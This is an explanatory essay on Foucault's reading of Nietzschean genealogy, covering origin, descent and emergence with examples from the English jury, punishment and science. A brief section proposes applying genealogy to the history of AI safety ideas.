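# Foucault's reading of Nietzschean genealogy, and what it can show about the history of AI safety ideas

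## What is Foucault's essay on Nietzsche, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Nietzsche, Genealogy, History* (1971) is an essay by Michel Foucault (1926–1984), the French philosopher and historian best known for books on madness, prisons and sexuality. It is both a close reading of the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) and a statement of how Foucault thought historians should work. Foucault argues, roughly, that they should stop looking for the moment when a thing first appeared in its true form, because there was no such moment. In his view, morality, reason and punishment formed from accidents, quarrels and borrowed parts, and historians should find these and describe them without making them seem more orderly than they were. He calls this kind of history genealogy, a word taken from Nietzsche.

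Foucault wrote the essay for *Hommage à Jean Hyppolite*, a volume in honour of the French Hegel scholar. The English translation appeared in 1977 in *Language, Counter-Memory, Practice*, a selection of Foucault's essays and interviews. The essay came at a turning point in his work. According to *I am simply a Nietzschean*, an essay comparing the two thinkers, Foucault had claimed until about 1970 to practise "archaeology" and not genealogy. The English text has 64 footnotes, most of them to Nietzsche, and it is often hard to tell where Foucault is reporting Nietzsche's view and where he is giving his own.

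The essay has seven numbered parts.

1. Foucault describes genealogy as slow, patient work on documents, and faults Paul Rée, once a close friend of Nietzsche's, for writing the history of morality as a straight line.
2. Foucault sorts out Nietzsche's vocabulary for "origin" and gives three reasons to distrust the search for one.
3. The subject here is descent, the many separate ancestries of a present idea or practice, and the marks they leave on the human body.
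4. Next comes emergence, the moment when something arises out of a conflict, often because one group has seized another's rules and turned them to a new use.
5. Genealogy gets a second name, "effective" history, and Foucault contrasts it with the kind that claims to judge the past from somewhere outside time.
6. Foucault turns the method on historians themselves and gives their trade an unflattering pedigree that goes back to Socrates.
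7. The last part proposes three uses for such a history (parody, the breaking up of identities, and the sacrifice of the person who seeks knowledge), each a reworking of a kind of history that Nietzsche had discussed in 1874.

Much of this depends on three German words, *Ursprung*, *Herkunft* and *Entstehung*, all of which English translators have commonly rendered as "origin".

### Nietzsche's book

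Foucault took the word "genealogy" from Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). Nietzsche wrote the book in two summer months and thought of it as a small polemical pamphlet that might help to sell his earlier books. It consists of a preface and three essays. In the preface, Nietzsche asks what our moral values are worth, above all compassion and self-denial, whose value most people in nineteenth-century Europe took for granted. He argues that to answer this, one has to know the conditions under which the values grew up. The history is a means to that end, and Nietzsche says that hypotheses about the origin of morality were only one of many routes to the question of its value.

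The first essay is about two pairs of words, "good and bad" and "good and evil". Nietzsche imagines a society of masters and slaves. The masters call themselves good, meaning strong, noble and happy, and use "bad" as an afterthought for people unlike them. The slaves cannot hit back, and their resentment (Nietzsche uses the French word *ressentiment*) eventually leads them to invent values of their own. They call the masters evil, and then call themselves good because they are nothing like the masters. They also come to believe that the strong are free to be weak, which lets them blame the strong for their strength and take credit for their own weakness as if they had chosen it. Nietzsche ascribes this revolt to the ancient Jews and makes Christianity its heir, in language that later antisemites found easy to use, though his target is the morality of Christian Europe. His evidence is largely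 etymological, and mixed. The German *schlecht*, "bad", did once mean "plain" or "simple", as he says. His suggestion that *gut*, "good", is the same word as the name of the Goths is a guess that has not held up.

The second essay is about guilt and punishment. Nietzsche begins by asking how an animal that forgets easily, and is healthier for it, became able to make promises. His answer is pain, because people remember what hurts. The German word for guilt, *Schuld*, also means debt, and Nietzsche takes this as a clue that moral guilt descends from dealings between creditors and debtors, in which an unpaid creditor could take satisfaction in the debtor's suffering. He traces bad conscience to a different source. Once people lived in settled societies, they could no longer direct their aggression at outsiders or each other, so they turned it on themselves. Religion then enlarged the debt.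 Tribes felt they owed something to their ancestors, the ancestors came to be seen as gods, and the Christian God became a creditor whom nobody could repay.

In the third essay, Nietzsche asks why anyone would make an ideal of self-denial, such as poverty, fasting and chastity. He calls this the ascetic ideal and explains it through the role of the priest. The weak suffer and want to know why. Nietzsche thinks they suffer because they are weak, and that there is no reason for their weakness. But people bear suffering far better when they think it has a point, and the priest gives them a reason by telling them they suffer because they are sinful. The resentment that the slaves had aimed at their masters now turns inward. This makes their suffering worse, but it gives them a goal, and for a long time it was the only one available. Nietzsche thinks even modern atheists still hold to the ascetic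 ideal, because they have replaced God with an unconditional faith in truth.

### Paul Rée, and what was wrong with usefulness

Nietzsche's preface and Foucault's first page both criticize Paul Rée (1849–1901), a German philosopher, later a physician, who published *The Origin of the Moral Sensations* in 1877. Rée's two main books did not appear in English until his *Basic Writings* (2003), so for over a century most English readers knew him as the person Nietzsche attacked.

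Rée's theory had two steps. The first, taken from Charles Darwin, was that unselfish behaviour spread because tribes whose members helped one another tended to beat tribes whose members did not. The second, which was Rée's own, was meant to explain why people also call such behaviour *good*. Rée supposed that people at first praised unselfish acts because they benefited from them. The praise became a habit, everyone forgot the reason for it, and in the end the acts seemed good in themselves.

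Nietzsche has two main objections to Rée's account. The first is that the powerful invented the word "good" to describe themselves, so it came neither from the people who received kindness nor from any idea of usefulness. This objection depends on his story of masters and slaves. The second is that people could not have forgotten that unselfish acts were useful, because the acts never stopped being useful and people saw this every day. This objection seems weaker, since people often benefit from honesty and still admire it without thinking of the benefit. Nietzsche's more serious complaint, which underlies both objections, is that Rée assumed morality *is* unselfishness and therefore found unselfishness at its origin.

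In the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche attacks a position of Rée's that he had once shared. He also claims to have said no to Rée's book sentence by sentence, which is not credible. Paul Loeb's review of Robin Small's *Nietzsche and Rée* (2005) recounts that the two men worked side by side in Sorrento in the autumn of 1876, and that Rée inscribed Nietzsche's copy to "the father of this work" from "its mother". As late as 1880, Nietzsche was still putting forward Rée's theory that moral actions are those whose original motive, usefulness, people have forgotten.

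Foucault's criticism is broader than Nietzsche's and does not require anyone to believe in Nietzsche's masters. Foucault writes that Rée assumed "words had kept their meaning", desires had always pointed the same way and ideas had kept their logic. If "good" meant one thing to a warrior and another to a monk, a historian cannot trace the usefulness of a single thing called goodness from start to finish. Foucault is a little unfair in calling Rée's history linear, since it includes a large mistake, the forgetting, and Rée thought that exposing this mistake counted as a criticism of moral language. But usefulness does run through the whole of Rée's story, and both critics reject that continuity. Nietzsche had jokingly advised Rée to give up speculating into the blue in favour of grey, the colour of what one can document. Foucault alludes to this joke in his opening sentence, which calls genealogy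 "gray, meticulous, and patiently documentary".

### Genealogy, teleology, contingency

Nietzsche never properly defined genealogy. *Nietzsche's Genealogy in Its Relation to History and Philosophy* (2022) counts at least 36 uses of the word in his writings, many of them just the title of *On the Genealogy of Morality*. A workable definition, closer to Foucault's usage than to the dictionary's, is a history of how something that seems timeless or unified was put together from accidents, struggles and unrelated parts. The weekend, for example, feels like a natural unit, but nobody planned it as one. Sunday comes from Christian worship, and Saturday joined it much later, through bargaining between workers and employers and, in some American factories, because Jewish workers wanted to keep their Sabbath.

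Teleology means explaining a development by the end it was supposedly heading towards. A married couple does this when they tell the story of their twenties as though every earlier break-up had been leading them to each other. Historians do it too. Foucault's example is punishment, which people now often justify as a deterrent. At various times people have also punished to take revenge, compensate a victim or get rid of an aggressor, so it would be a mistake to read deterrence back into the whole history as its purpose. Nietzsche had already made the general point in the second essay, that how a thing came to exist and what people now use it for are separate questions, and the answer to one is no guide to the other.

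Something is contingent if it came about but could have failed to, or could have turned out differently. Suppose a couple met because one of them missed a train. Their marriage is contingent on that, but it still had causes, such as the train leaving on time, and the missed train has no bearing on whether the marriage is good. Something that came about by luck can also be very hard to undo, like the side of the road on which a country drives. People who learn that something is contingent tend to conclude that it is arbitrary or unjustified, but those are different claims.

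### The ideas about AI

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. People disagree about its boundaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, reviews the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has chapters on assessing risk and building trustworthy systems, with headings that range from software verification to the study of how people might lose control of an AI.

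Alignment, a large part of AI safety, means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers or users intend. A system can be highly capable but badly aligned if it is good at achieving something nobody wanted. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined, for example by a tyranny that never ends. Many people work on AI safety because they think advanced AI poses such a risk; others care more about nearer and smaller harms. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It focused largely on global poverty at first and has since become a major source of people and money for AI safety.

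AI safety ideas are a tempting subject for a genealogist because so much of the argument about them is already about where they came from. Critics of the fear that AI could cause human extinction often trace it to science fiction, to the transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits) or to the rich donors who have paid for much of the research, and they expect the listener to think less of it. Supporters point to more respectable ancestors, such as the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who both warned decades ago that people might lose control of their machines. Hardly anyone in this dispute brings up the history without meaning to judge the ideas, whereas *Friedrich Nietzsche’s Genealogy of Modern Morality*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, describes a genealogy as purely descriptive, with no verdict on its subject.

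Both sides also assume there is one family, which is far from obvious. Engineers were checking whether software met its specification long before effective altruism existed, and most of them were not thinking about human extinction. Somebody had to group that work and the fear of extinction under one name.

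## Why does Foucault reject the search for origins?

In the second part of his essay, Foucault objects to the search for a first moment when a thing was already fully itself, which would settle what it really is. *I am simply a Nietzschean* gives the example of believers who trace the Ten Commandments to God and think this origin makes the commandments binding. Foucault does not object to most historical questions about origins, such as when and why the weekend began.

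### Two uses of *Ursprung*

Foucault finds both kinds of question behind one German word in Nietzsche, *Ursprung*. In what Foucault calls its unstressed use, the word is neutral, and Nietzsche uses it interchangeably with *Entstehung*, *Herkunft* or *Geburt* (birth), for instance when he writes about the beginnings of guilt or of logic.

Nietzsche uses *Ursprung* in the stressed sense when he contrasts it with another word or is being ironic. Foucault's example of the contrast is the opening of *Human, All-Too-Human* (1878), where Nietzsche asks how anything could arise from its opposite, such as reason from unreason, or living for others from egoism. He says metaphysical philosophers deny that it could, and give whatever they value most a "miraculous origin" (*Wunderursprung*), straight from the essence of things. Nietzsche instead proposes a "historical philosophy", which he also calls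 a chemistry of moral and religious ideas. He suspects it will show that the most beautiful colours came from base materials.

Foucault's examples of the ironic use are passages where Nietzsche promises an origin and delivers something embarrassing. Nietzsche finds the foundation of morality, which philosophers have sought since Plato, in "detestable, narrowminded conclusions". He calls the origin of religion an *Erfindung*, an invention. Arthur Schopenhauer, the German philosopher whom the young Nietzsche revered, had derived religion from a human need for metaphysics. In one of the passages Foucault cites, Nietzsche reverses the order, arguing that religion first got people used to the thought of another world, and that the need for metaphysics is the emptiness they felt once they stopped believing in it.

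Foucault emphasized the word "invention" in the early 1970s. Dalla Vecchia (2014), in *Foucault, Nietzsche*, traces the contrast between *Ursprung* (origin) and *Erfindung* (invention) through three of Foucault's texts from 1971 to 1973. Chaves, in *Nos arquivos de Foucault* (2023), quotes a 1973 lecture in Rio de Janeiro in which Foucault said that Nietzsche writes "invention" so as not to write "origin". An origin is already there to be discovered, whereas an invention has makers, who worked with what they had and might have made something else or nothing at all. The word "invention" can also suggest deliberate fraud, and Foucault encourages this reading by mentioning sleight of hand and black magicians, but his argument does not require that anyone planned a religion.

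Foucault's best evidence that Nietzsche meant the contrast is the preface to the *Genealogy*, where Nietzsche calls his own subject the *Herkunft* of moral prejudices. He keeps *Ursprung* for Rée's work and for a question from his youth that now amuses him, whether God was responsible for the origin of evil. Foucault admits that Nietzsche has dropped the distinction again by the end of the same preface. Foucault knew the usage was untidy. According to Chaves, he checked the French translations against the German and kept separate groups of notes for *Ursprung*, *Herkunft* and *Entstehung*. Whether Nietzsche drew this contrast is open to dispute, but the case against origins does not depend on it.

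### Essence, and the example of reason

Foucault finds three assumptions in the search for an origin: that a thing has an essence older than its history, that it is at its best when new, and that the truth about it lies at its beginning.

Foucault rejects the search for origins because it assumes that a thing has an essence, something that makes it what it is, before it has a history. On that assumption, a historian of punishment should look past the odd things people have done in its name to find what punishment really is. Foucault writes that things "have no essence", or else that their essence came together bit by bit, out of parts from elsewhere. Nietzsche had made a similar point about words in *Human, All-Too-Human*. People speak of "the moral feeling" or "the religious feeling" as if each were one thing, he writes, when each is a stream with a hundred sources, and a single word is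 "no security for the unity of the thing".

One of Foucault's two examples is liberty. Following Nietzsche, he calls it an "invention of the ruling classes" and not something fundamental to human nature. He does not argue for this, and the passage he cites is about the doctrine of free will, which is not quite the same thing.

His other example is reason, which Nietzsche had joked came into the world irrationally, by accident. Foucault adds that scholars' devotion to truth and their exact methods came from their passions, including their "reciprocal hatred", their endless fanatical arguments and their wish to beat one another. He says these personal conflicts "slowly forged the weapons of reason".

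The footnote in the English translation cites section 34 of *Human, All-Too-Human*, which is about whether people can bear to live with untruth. Section 634, where Nietzsche describes how the quarrels developed, fits far better. People cared about their own "truth", which mostly meant getting their way. At first they settled disputes by appealing to authorities. Then they looked for harmful consequences in an opponent's theory and concluded that the theory must be wrong. Later they criticized one another's methods, which sharpened the methods until "real truths could be discovered".

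The history of calculus has a similar case. In 1734 George Berkeley, an Irish philosopher and clergyman, attacked the new mathematics, largely to embarrass mathematicians who looked down on the mysteries of religion. He pointed out that they treated certain tiny quantities as nonzero at one step of a calculation and as zero at the next. His criticism was correct despite his hostile motive. Colin Maclaurin wrote a long treatise partly in reply, and in the nineteenth century mathematicians rebuilt calculus in a way that avoided the problem.

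Foucault leaves out the end of Nietzsche's story, where the methods improve and people find things out, and this changes its point. Nietzsche's version helps to explain why reason works, since people who dislike you will check your argument more carefully than your friends do. Foucault's version sounds more like an exposure. He was harsher still in lectures from the same period. Declercq (2025), in *L'ombre de Nietzsche*, a review of the 2024 edition, quotes him as concluding that knowledge is of the same order as malice, savagery and murder. But the scholars' quarrels show at most that knowledge grew out of such things, which is a much weaker claim. Foucault did not pretend to be a faithful commentator, however. Dalla Vecchia quotes him telling his audience in 1973 that he had used Nietzsche's text for his own interests.

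### Lowly beginnings

The belief that things are best at their origin is common outside philosophy too. Members of a political party hold it when they call for a return to the founders' ideals, and so do people who pay extra for the original recipe. Foucault describes the belief in religious terms, saying people imagine that things came "dazzling from the hands of a creator", before the Fall and before time could spoil them.

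Foucault answers that "historical beginnings are lowly", by which he means ridiculous rather than humble in a dignified way. He cites Nietzsche's remark that people used to prove humanity's greatness by pointing to its divine birth, but can no longer take that path because a monkey stands at the entrance. Foucault stops quoting there, but Nietzsche goes on to say that people now look for their greatness in where humanity is going, and that this will not help them either, because the funeral urn of the last man stands at the end of that path.

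As history, the claim that things have lowly beginnings is overstated. Many things did begin in a muddle, but the metric system began with a commission of eminent scientists who wanted to serve all peoples at all times, and it succeeded. Historians who expect everything to have a lowly beginning have only replaced one rule about beginnings with another. Nietzsche warns against a similar swap in *Human, All-Too-Human*. He says people commonly infer that an opinion is true because it makes them happy, and free spirits who see this mistake are tempted to make the equally bad inference that an opinion is true because it hurts. Pointing to our monkey ancestry is a good reply to someone who bases human dignity on divine ancestry, but it doesn't undermine the dignity of humans for people who base it on something else, such as what humans can do.

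### Truth

Foucault's prose is densest on the subject of truth, but he seems to be attacking the assumption that words and things once matched perfectly, that later talk obscured this match, and that knowledge means recovering it. People who say that the first Christians must have understood Jesus best because they were closest to him make a similar assumption.

The more modest of Foucault's two replies is that the concern for truth has its own history. He takes the outline of that history from a page of Nietzsche's *Twilight of the Idols*. Truth was at first available to the wise. Then the pious moved it to a world out of reach, where it served as both a consolation and a command, and in the end philosophers dropped it as a useless notion. (The stages correspond roughly to Plato, then Christianity and Kant, then what came after them.) The outline is a caricature, but it seems right that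 people in different periods have disagreed about who can know the truth, how, and why anyone should want to, and that a historian can document those disagreements.

Foucault's bolder reply is that behind truth there is only an "ancient proliferation of errors". On this view, truth is a kind of error that nobody can refute because history has hardened it. A history of beliefs could not establish this. People once thought the sun went round the earth and now think the reverse, which is compatible with their having been wrong then and being right now. To conclude that both beliefs are errors, one needs a philosophical theory of truth, and that theory would cast doubt on the genealogist's own findings.

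### What can mixed beginnings prove?

Historians can use evidence to test much of what Foucault asserts in these pages, including whether scholars' quarrels improved their methods and whether rulers had a special interest in the idea of free will. Foucault himself offers very little of this evidence. He opens the essay by praising patient work on documents, but his account of reason includes no scholars' names, dates or particular quarrels, only references to Nietzsche.

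The claim that things have no essence is philosophical, and historical evidence alone cannot settle it. Even if historians found that everything began as a jumble of accidents and borrowed parts, it would not follow that nothing has an essence. Water is a counterexample. Philosophers call it a natural kind, meaning a grouping that reflects how the world is built and not just what people find convenient. Water was always H₂O, though the history of its discovery is full of the rivalry and error that Foucault emphasizes. For some two thousand years, most learned Europeans thought water was an element. In the 1780s Henry Cavendish, James Watt and Antoine Lavoisier all helped show that it is a compound, and a bitter dispute followed over who had discovered this first. Cavendish explained his results in terms of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, and John Dalton later thought that water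 contained one atom of hydrogen for each atom of oxygen.

Water itself has mixed beginnings, as does people's knowledge of it, so the example holds even if Foucault is interested in the history of things themselves. Water formed from hydrogen and oxygen, which have separate histories and are nothing like water. Nietzsche's comparison with chemistry has the same difficulty, since a dye that chemists make from coal tar has an exact composition even if the tar is a base material.

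Foucault's better defence is that he was writing about values, morality, asceticism and knowledge, which he lists as the subjects of genealogy at the end of this part of the essay. At least the first three seem different from water, because they consist largely of what people do and think and have no underlying molecular structure. If people have punished for five unrelated reasons, there may be no further fact about what punishment is really for.

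Even among human practices, though, a mixed beginning does not rule out an essence. Chess developed over about a thousand years in India, Persia, the Arab world and Europe, and the queen got its present powers only in the late fifteenth century. Yet chess now has exact rules, and someone who moves a rook diagonally is not playing it. So chess has something like an essence, which people made late in its history. Foucault's sentence allows for this when it mentions essences that people put together piecemeal, but it also makes the much stronger claim that things have no essence at all. He joins the two claims with an "or", as though it hardly mattered which was true. *I am simply a Nietzschean* reads the sentence modestly, as a way to stop our values from looking inevitable without destroying or vindicating them, and the weaker claim is enough for that.

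A follower of Plato could reject even the weaker claim by saying that justice was always one thing and that people gradually discovered it, as they did the prime numbers. Nietzsche saw that history cannot refute this kind of view. In *Human, All-Too-Human* he grants that a metaphysical world might exist. He argues only that people will lose interest in it once they can explain religion, art and morality without it, and that knowing about it would be even less useful than a chemical analysis of water is to a sailor in a storm.

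This is a more modest claim than Foucault's, and a better argument. It also gives us a way to test a supposed essence, by asking whether it helps explain the history. The composition of water helps explain why chemists who disagreed about theory kept finding about two volumes of hydrogen to one of oxygen, since the gases combine in those proportions. Churches, workers and employers account for the whole history of the weekend, so an essence would add nothing to the explanation.

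Reason is an awkward example for Foucault, who chose it as a thing that has no nature. If certain ways of arguing kept winning among people who agreed on little else, a plausible explanation is that they were better at finding out what was true, as Nietzsche says in section 634. Reason would then have something like a nature. Foucault could answer that the winners often won because they had richer patrons or got to decide what counted as winning. No doubt some did, but finding out how many would mean going through the quarrels one at a time.

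## What do descent and emergence mean?

Foucault suggests that historians look for descent and emergence instead of essences. Descent (*Herkunft*) is the many separate lines of ancestry that combine in a present idea or practice. Emergence (*Entstehung*) is the moment when something arises, or takes on a new use, out of a conflict of forces.

The English criminal jury, which Foucault does not discuss, has a well-documented descent and emergence. Norman kings summoned groups of neighbours to answer questions on oath, mostly about who held which land and what they owed for it. In 1166 Henry II ordered similar groups to name the suspected criminals in their district. People believed that God then revealed who was guilty through ordeals, such as lowering the suspect into a pool that a priest had blessed. In 1215 a church council in Rome forbade priests to take part. This left English judges with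 no way to try suspects, and over the next few years, without planning a new kind of trial, they began asking the neighbours to decide who was guilty. The land inquiries and the lists of suspects belong to the jury's descent. Its emergence was the improvising after 1215, when the church's ban conflicted with the king's need for verdicts.

### Many ancestors

In everyday German, a person's *Herkunft* is their background. Foucault starts from this sense of the word, meaning a long-standing tie to a group, maintained by blood, tradition or social class. People usually explain someone by their background, as when they attribute a man's reserve to his being English. Foucault wants historians instead to break the label "English" down into marks smaller than the individual, such as one grandmother's accent, a way of standing picked up in the army, or a habit of saving string that began in a wartime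 shortage. Other people share some of these marks, but probably nobody else has the same set, and several of them have little to do with England.

His example comes from *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), where Nietzsche mocks Germans who explained their complexity by saying they had two souls. Nietzsche thought two was far too few, given how many peoples they descended from. Germans were arguing about their ancestry at the time. Chaves mentions a survey, published around 1885, that classed 31% of the population as blond, 14% as dark and 54% as something in between. The physician Rudolf Virchow stressed the mixture, against nationalists who believed in a German race.

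Foucault treats concepts the same way. Behind what looks like a single idea, he expects to find countless events that produced, helped or hindered it, and he calls its beginnings "numberless". Historians can't trace them all, just as no genealogist can fill in the billion or so places in a family tree thirty generations back. Foucault tells historians to look in unpromising places, but gives no rule for choosing among the lines they find there. A sensible rule is to keep the lines without which the thing being traced would have been noticeably different. The land inquiries pass this test because they supplied the practice of putting neighbours on oath.

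Foucault's own selection is lopsided because he tells the historian to identify accidents, deviations, reversals, errors, false appraisals and faulty calculations, but not the occasions when somebody got something right. A history of surgery written this way would cover bloodletting but omit the adoption of handwashing.

### An unreliable inheritance

Foucault compares a tradition to ground that can give way under those who inherit it. He describes an inheritance as an "unstable assemblage of faults, fissures, and heterogeneous layers," whereas people often imagine it as property that each generation adds to and hands on.

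English law inherited something like this along with the jury. The jury was a substitute for the judgment of God, and judges thought they could use one only if the accused agreed. Some people refused, often because a convicted felon's family would lose his property. Judges eventually had those who refused pressed under heavy weights until they consented or died, a practice Parliament did not end until 1772. Requiring consent had made some sense in the 1220s, when jury trial was new. The pressing came from later judges, who would neither drop the requirement nor let people escape trial by refusing.

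Foucault says that tracing lines like these should not become a search for an ancestor that still secretly controls the present. The genealogist's duty, he writes, "is not to demonstrate that the past actively exists in the present", animating it from within and fixing the form of everything that follows. He also says genealogy does not map the destiny of a people. People make the mistake he has in mind when they say that the jury is really a tax inquiry or, more commonly, that it is really the ancient liberty of free Englishmen.

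### The scholar's father

Foucault's best example of descent is the scholar who collects facts and weighs them without taking sides. He traces this scholar's "pure" devotion to objectivity back to the scribe's official papers and the lawyer's pleadings, and he calls the scribe and the lawyer the scholar's father.

In *On the origin of scholars*, a section of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche says that scholars come from every class, but that a trained eye can usually detect the family trade in a scholar's book. The sons of clerks, whose fathers sorted papers, tend to think they have solved a problem once they have arranged it under headings. A lawyer's son wants first to win his case, and then perhaps to be right. The sons of Protestant ministers and schoolteachers think they have proved something when they have said it warmly, because people believed their fathers. Nietzsche, himself the son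 of a Lutheran pastor, offers no evidence for any of this. He says Jewish scholars, by contrast, expect to be disbelieved, and so prize logic, which can force even the prejudiced to agree. He means this as high praise, though it rests on a stereotype, and it is his example of descent improving a scholar's work.

Foucault denies that the past lives on, but he borrows an example from Nietzsche that sounds very much like the past secretly animating the present. Nietzsche says that when a scholar feels a problem is finished, it is usually an ancestor in his "blood and instincts" who approves of the job. Foucault doesn't mention this difficulty.

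The two can be reconciled if the denial is narrower than it first sounds. A lawyer's son may argue like a lawyer because he grew up listening to one. This is an ordinary effect of the past, and historians could not write history without mentioning such effects. Foucault has to reject only the further idea that scholarship is therefore advocacy in disguise, and that everything scholars have done since merely develops what was already present in the courtroom. A habit that came from the courtroom can serve a quite different purpose in a laboratory.

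Words and institutions give better evidence of the scholar's descent than blood does. The English word "fact" comes from the Latin for a deed. In the law courts it meant something a person had done, which a jury had to establish, and lawyers still speak of an accessory after the fact. Writers on nature took up the phrase "matter of fact" in the seventeenth century, when several of them, including Francis Bacon, had legal training. The scribe has left traces too. Historians know a great deal about the rent medieval villagers paid but very little about their jokes, because clerks recorded the rent.

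Foucault asks what knowledge could resist this kind of analysis, and clearly expects the answer "none". But a clerk's habit of writing everything down, including the figures his employer would rather not see, is a good one for a scientist. Knowing where the habit came from may even help, since it suggests what to check for. A reader who learns that a historian descends from lawyers, for example, can ask whether the historian has left out evidence for the other side.

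### The body

Foucault ends his account of descent with the body. He says descent marks the nerves, the temperament and the digestion, and that when fathers mistake effects for causes, or believe in an afterlife, their children's bodies suffer for it. This is wrong as biology, because children do not inherit their parents' mistakes in logic, but they do inherit diets, jobs and ideas about how to sit. Even genes can carry the marks of a way of life. Most of the world's adults digest milk sugar poorly, and those who digest it well mostly descend from peoples who kept animals for milk, though these peoples did not do so in order to change their descendants' digestion.

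Foucault thinks influence also runs from bodies to ideas. He quotes Nietzsche's suggestion about why anyone came to value a life of contemplation. In violent times, a tired or ill man stopped being dangerous for a while. He could not act on his gloomy thoughts, so he put them into words and became a thinker or a prophet. This might explain why such a man took up thinking, but tired and ill people have lived everywhere, and it does not explain why anyone listened to them.

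In his preparatory notes, Foucault collected more of Nietzsche's passages under *Herkunft* (descent) than under any other word, and Chaves thinks this was because of his interest in the body. One passage he copied out in German describes people in an age of dissolution who carry a mixed descent in their *Leib*, the living body as opposed to mere physical matter. Chaves sees the essay as part of a turn towards *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault's book on how prisons and other institutions train bodies.

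The essay goes too far, however, in calling the body "totally imprinted by history". Foucault later adds that nothing about people, even their bodies, is stable enough to be a basis for understanding one another. If that were true, a historian could not know anything about what the famine of 1315 was like. Nietzsche's theory that people remember what hurts also requires that people long ago felt pain much as people do now.

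### Emergence

To study emergence, Foucault asks what forces were at work when something appeared. He describes three situations, all from Nietzsche. In the first, a group is fighting for survival against enemies or harsh conditions, and the fight makes its members tough and alike. In the second, the group has won, its members turn on one another, and all sorts of individual differences appear.

In the third situation, a force begins to weaken, turns against itself, and recovers strength by imposing limits and torments that it presents as a higher morality. Foucault explains both the ascetic ideal and the Reformation this way. Nietzsche thought the Reformation had broken out where the church was least corrupt, and in Foucault's version, German Catholicism still had enough strength to attack itself. This is partly plausible, since Martin Luther was a devout friar and ordinary religious life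 in Germany around 1500 was intense. But the Reformation also needed printers and a prince willing to hide Luther from the emperor.

Foucault then claims that the adversaries share no common ground. His example is Nietzsche's story of the masters and the slaves, who, unlike boxers, have no shared ring or agreed rules. When the masters call themselves good and the slaves call them evil, each side has its own idea of what the question is. Foucault calls the gap between them a "non-place" and says the new values arise there and belong to neither side.

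From this he concludes that "no one is responsible for an emergence" and no one can take the credit. This is about right for the jury, since the bishops in Rome were thinking about the purity of priests and the judges about their backlog, but it is false as a general rule. In the 1440s King Sejong of Korea had a new alphabet made and announced that it was for ordinary people who could not express themselves in Chinese characters. Some of his scholars objected, so there was a conflict of forces, but Sejong was plainly responsible, and South Korea honours the alphabet with a public holiday. Nietzsche's story is also less anonymous than Foucault makes it, since Nietzsche says that the nobles themselves came up with "good".

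### Seizing the rules

Foucault thinks the winners of a fight set up rules, rituals and obligations that keep their victory going, and that humanity "proceeds from domination to domination". These rules, he says, satisfy violence and were never meant to moderate it. He rejects the familiar account of law in which people fight until they are exhausted and then agree on rules so that they can stop.

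Yet Foucault also says that rules are "empty in themselves" and that people can bend them to any purpose. In his account, history's successes belong to those who take over a set of rules, disguise themselves as its rightful users, and turn it against the people who first imposed it. He defines interpretation in the same way, as seizing a system of rules that has no essential meaning and giving it a new direction, rather than, as is usually thought, bringing out a meaning that was there all along. He sees the development of humanity as a series of such seizures.

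In 1670, people in England used two instruments that had once served the Crown, the jury and the writ of habeas corpus, to stay out of its prisons. The jury had begun with kings putting neighbours on oath to find out what they were owed, and the writ as an order to bring somebody to court. That year the authorities in London tried two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, over a meeting at which Penn had preached in the street. When the jurors would not convict, the court locked them up for two nights without food, and when they still refused, it fined them and sent them to prison until they paid. One of them, Edward Bushell, won his release with a writ of habeas corpus, and the chief justice who freed him ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdicts. This reversal was disguised in the way Foucault describes, since Penn claimed to be defending the ancient rights of Englishmen.

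But these rules were not empty. A jury puts the verdict in the hands of people who do not work for the prosecutor, and habeas corpus obliges a jailer to produce the prisoner and give a reason for holding him. Those features made both useful to prisoners, who could not have used the rack in the same way. Foucault's claim is better put as a matter of degree. Many rules can serve purposes their makers would have hated, but how far a rule can be repurposed depends on what it says.

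### What punishment is for

Nietzsche's fullest account of how old procedures get new uses is in sections 12 and 13 of the second essay of the *Genealogy*, where he discusses punishment. Earlier writers, Nietzsche complains, had a simple method. They picked a purpose that punishment serves, such as revenge or deterrence, put it at the beginning as the cause, and thought they had finished. Nietzsche's reason for keeping origin and use apart is that things change hands. Whatever exists, somebody stronger will sooner or later take over and put to a new use, and the new use will obscure the old one or wipe it out. (He attributes all this to a will to power, whereas Foucault puts more weight on chance.)

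He then separates the procedure of punishment, a fairly fixed sequence of acts, from its meaning, which keeps changing. He supposes that the procedure is older and that people read the purpose of punishing into it later. He infers this only from his general rule, but the prison fits it well. The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote in the third century that prisons were for holding people, not punishing them. For centuries afterwards, jails mainly held people awaiting trial, execution or the payment of their debts. The idea that locking people up would improve them was still fairly new in 1829, when Pennsylvania opened a prison where each inmate lived alone in a cell, in the hope that silence would lead him to repent.

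Nietzsche lists eleven meanings of punishment to show how varied they are. People have punished to make an offender harmless, to compensate the injured party (sometimes only with the pleasure of watching), and to stop a disturbance from spreading. They have punished to inspire fear of whoever is in charge, to cancel out the advantages a criminal had enjoyed, and to weed out bad stock, at times a whole family. Punishment has been a festival held to mock a beaten enemy, and a lesson for the offender or the onlookers to remember. It has been a fee owed to a ruler who protected the wrongdoer from avengers, a compromise with powerful clans that still claimed a right to revenge, and an act of war against an enemy of the peace. Nietzsche admits he drew the list from limited and random material. He deliberately omits the purpose most people would have named, making offenders feel guilty, because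 he thinks punishment rarely does this and mostly makes people harder and colder.

The list is not chronological, but a rough sequence appears a few pages earlier in the *Second Essay*. At first, a community treats a lawbreaker as a debtor who has attacked his creditor. It throws him out, and anyone may treat him as an enemy in war. As the community grows stronger, a single crime threatens it less. It begins to shield the offender from the people he has wronged, looks for a payment that will settle the matter, and tries to separate the man from his act. A strong enough community might let offenders go and call this mercy. If the community comes under threat, the harsh penalties return.

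Records from England support part of this, though the king appears less benevolent in them. In Anglo-Saxon law a killer owed a payment to the dead man's family, and often another to the king. By the end of the twelfth century the royal courts treated killing as an offence against the Crown. They hanged the killer, the king took his goods, and the family generally got nothing. The king had taken over a procedure for compensating families and used it for his own purposes.

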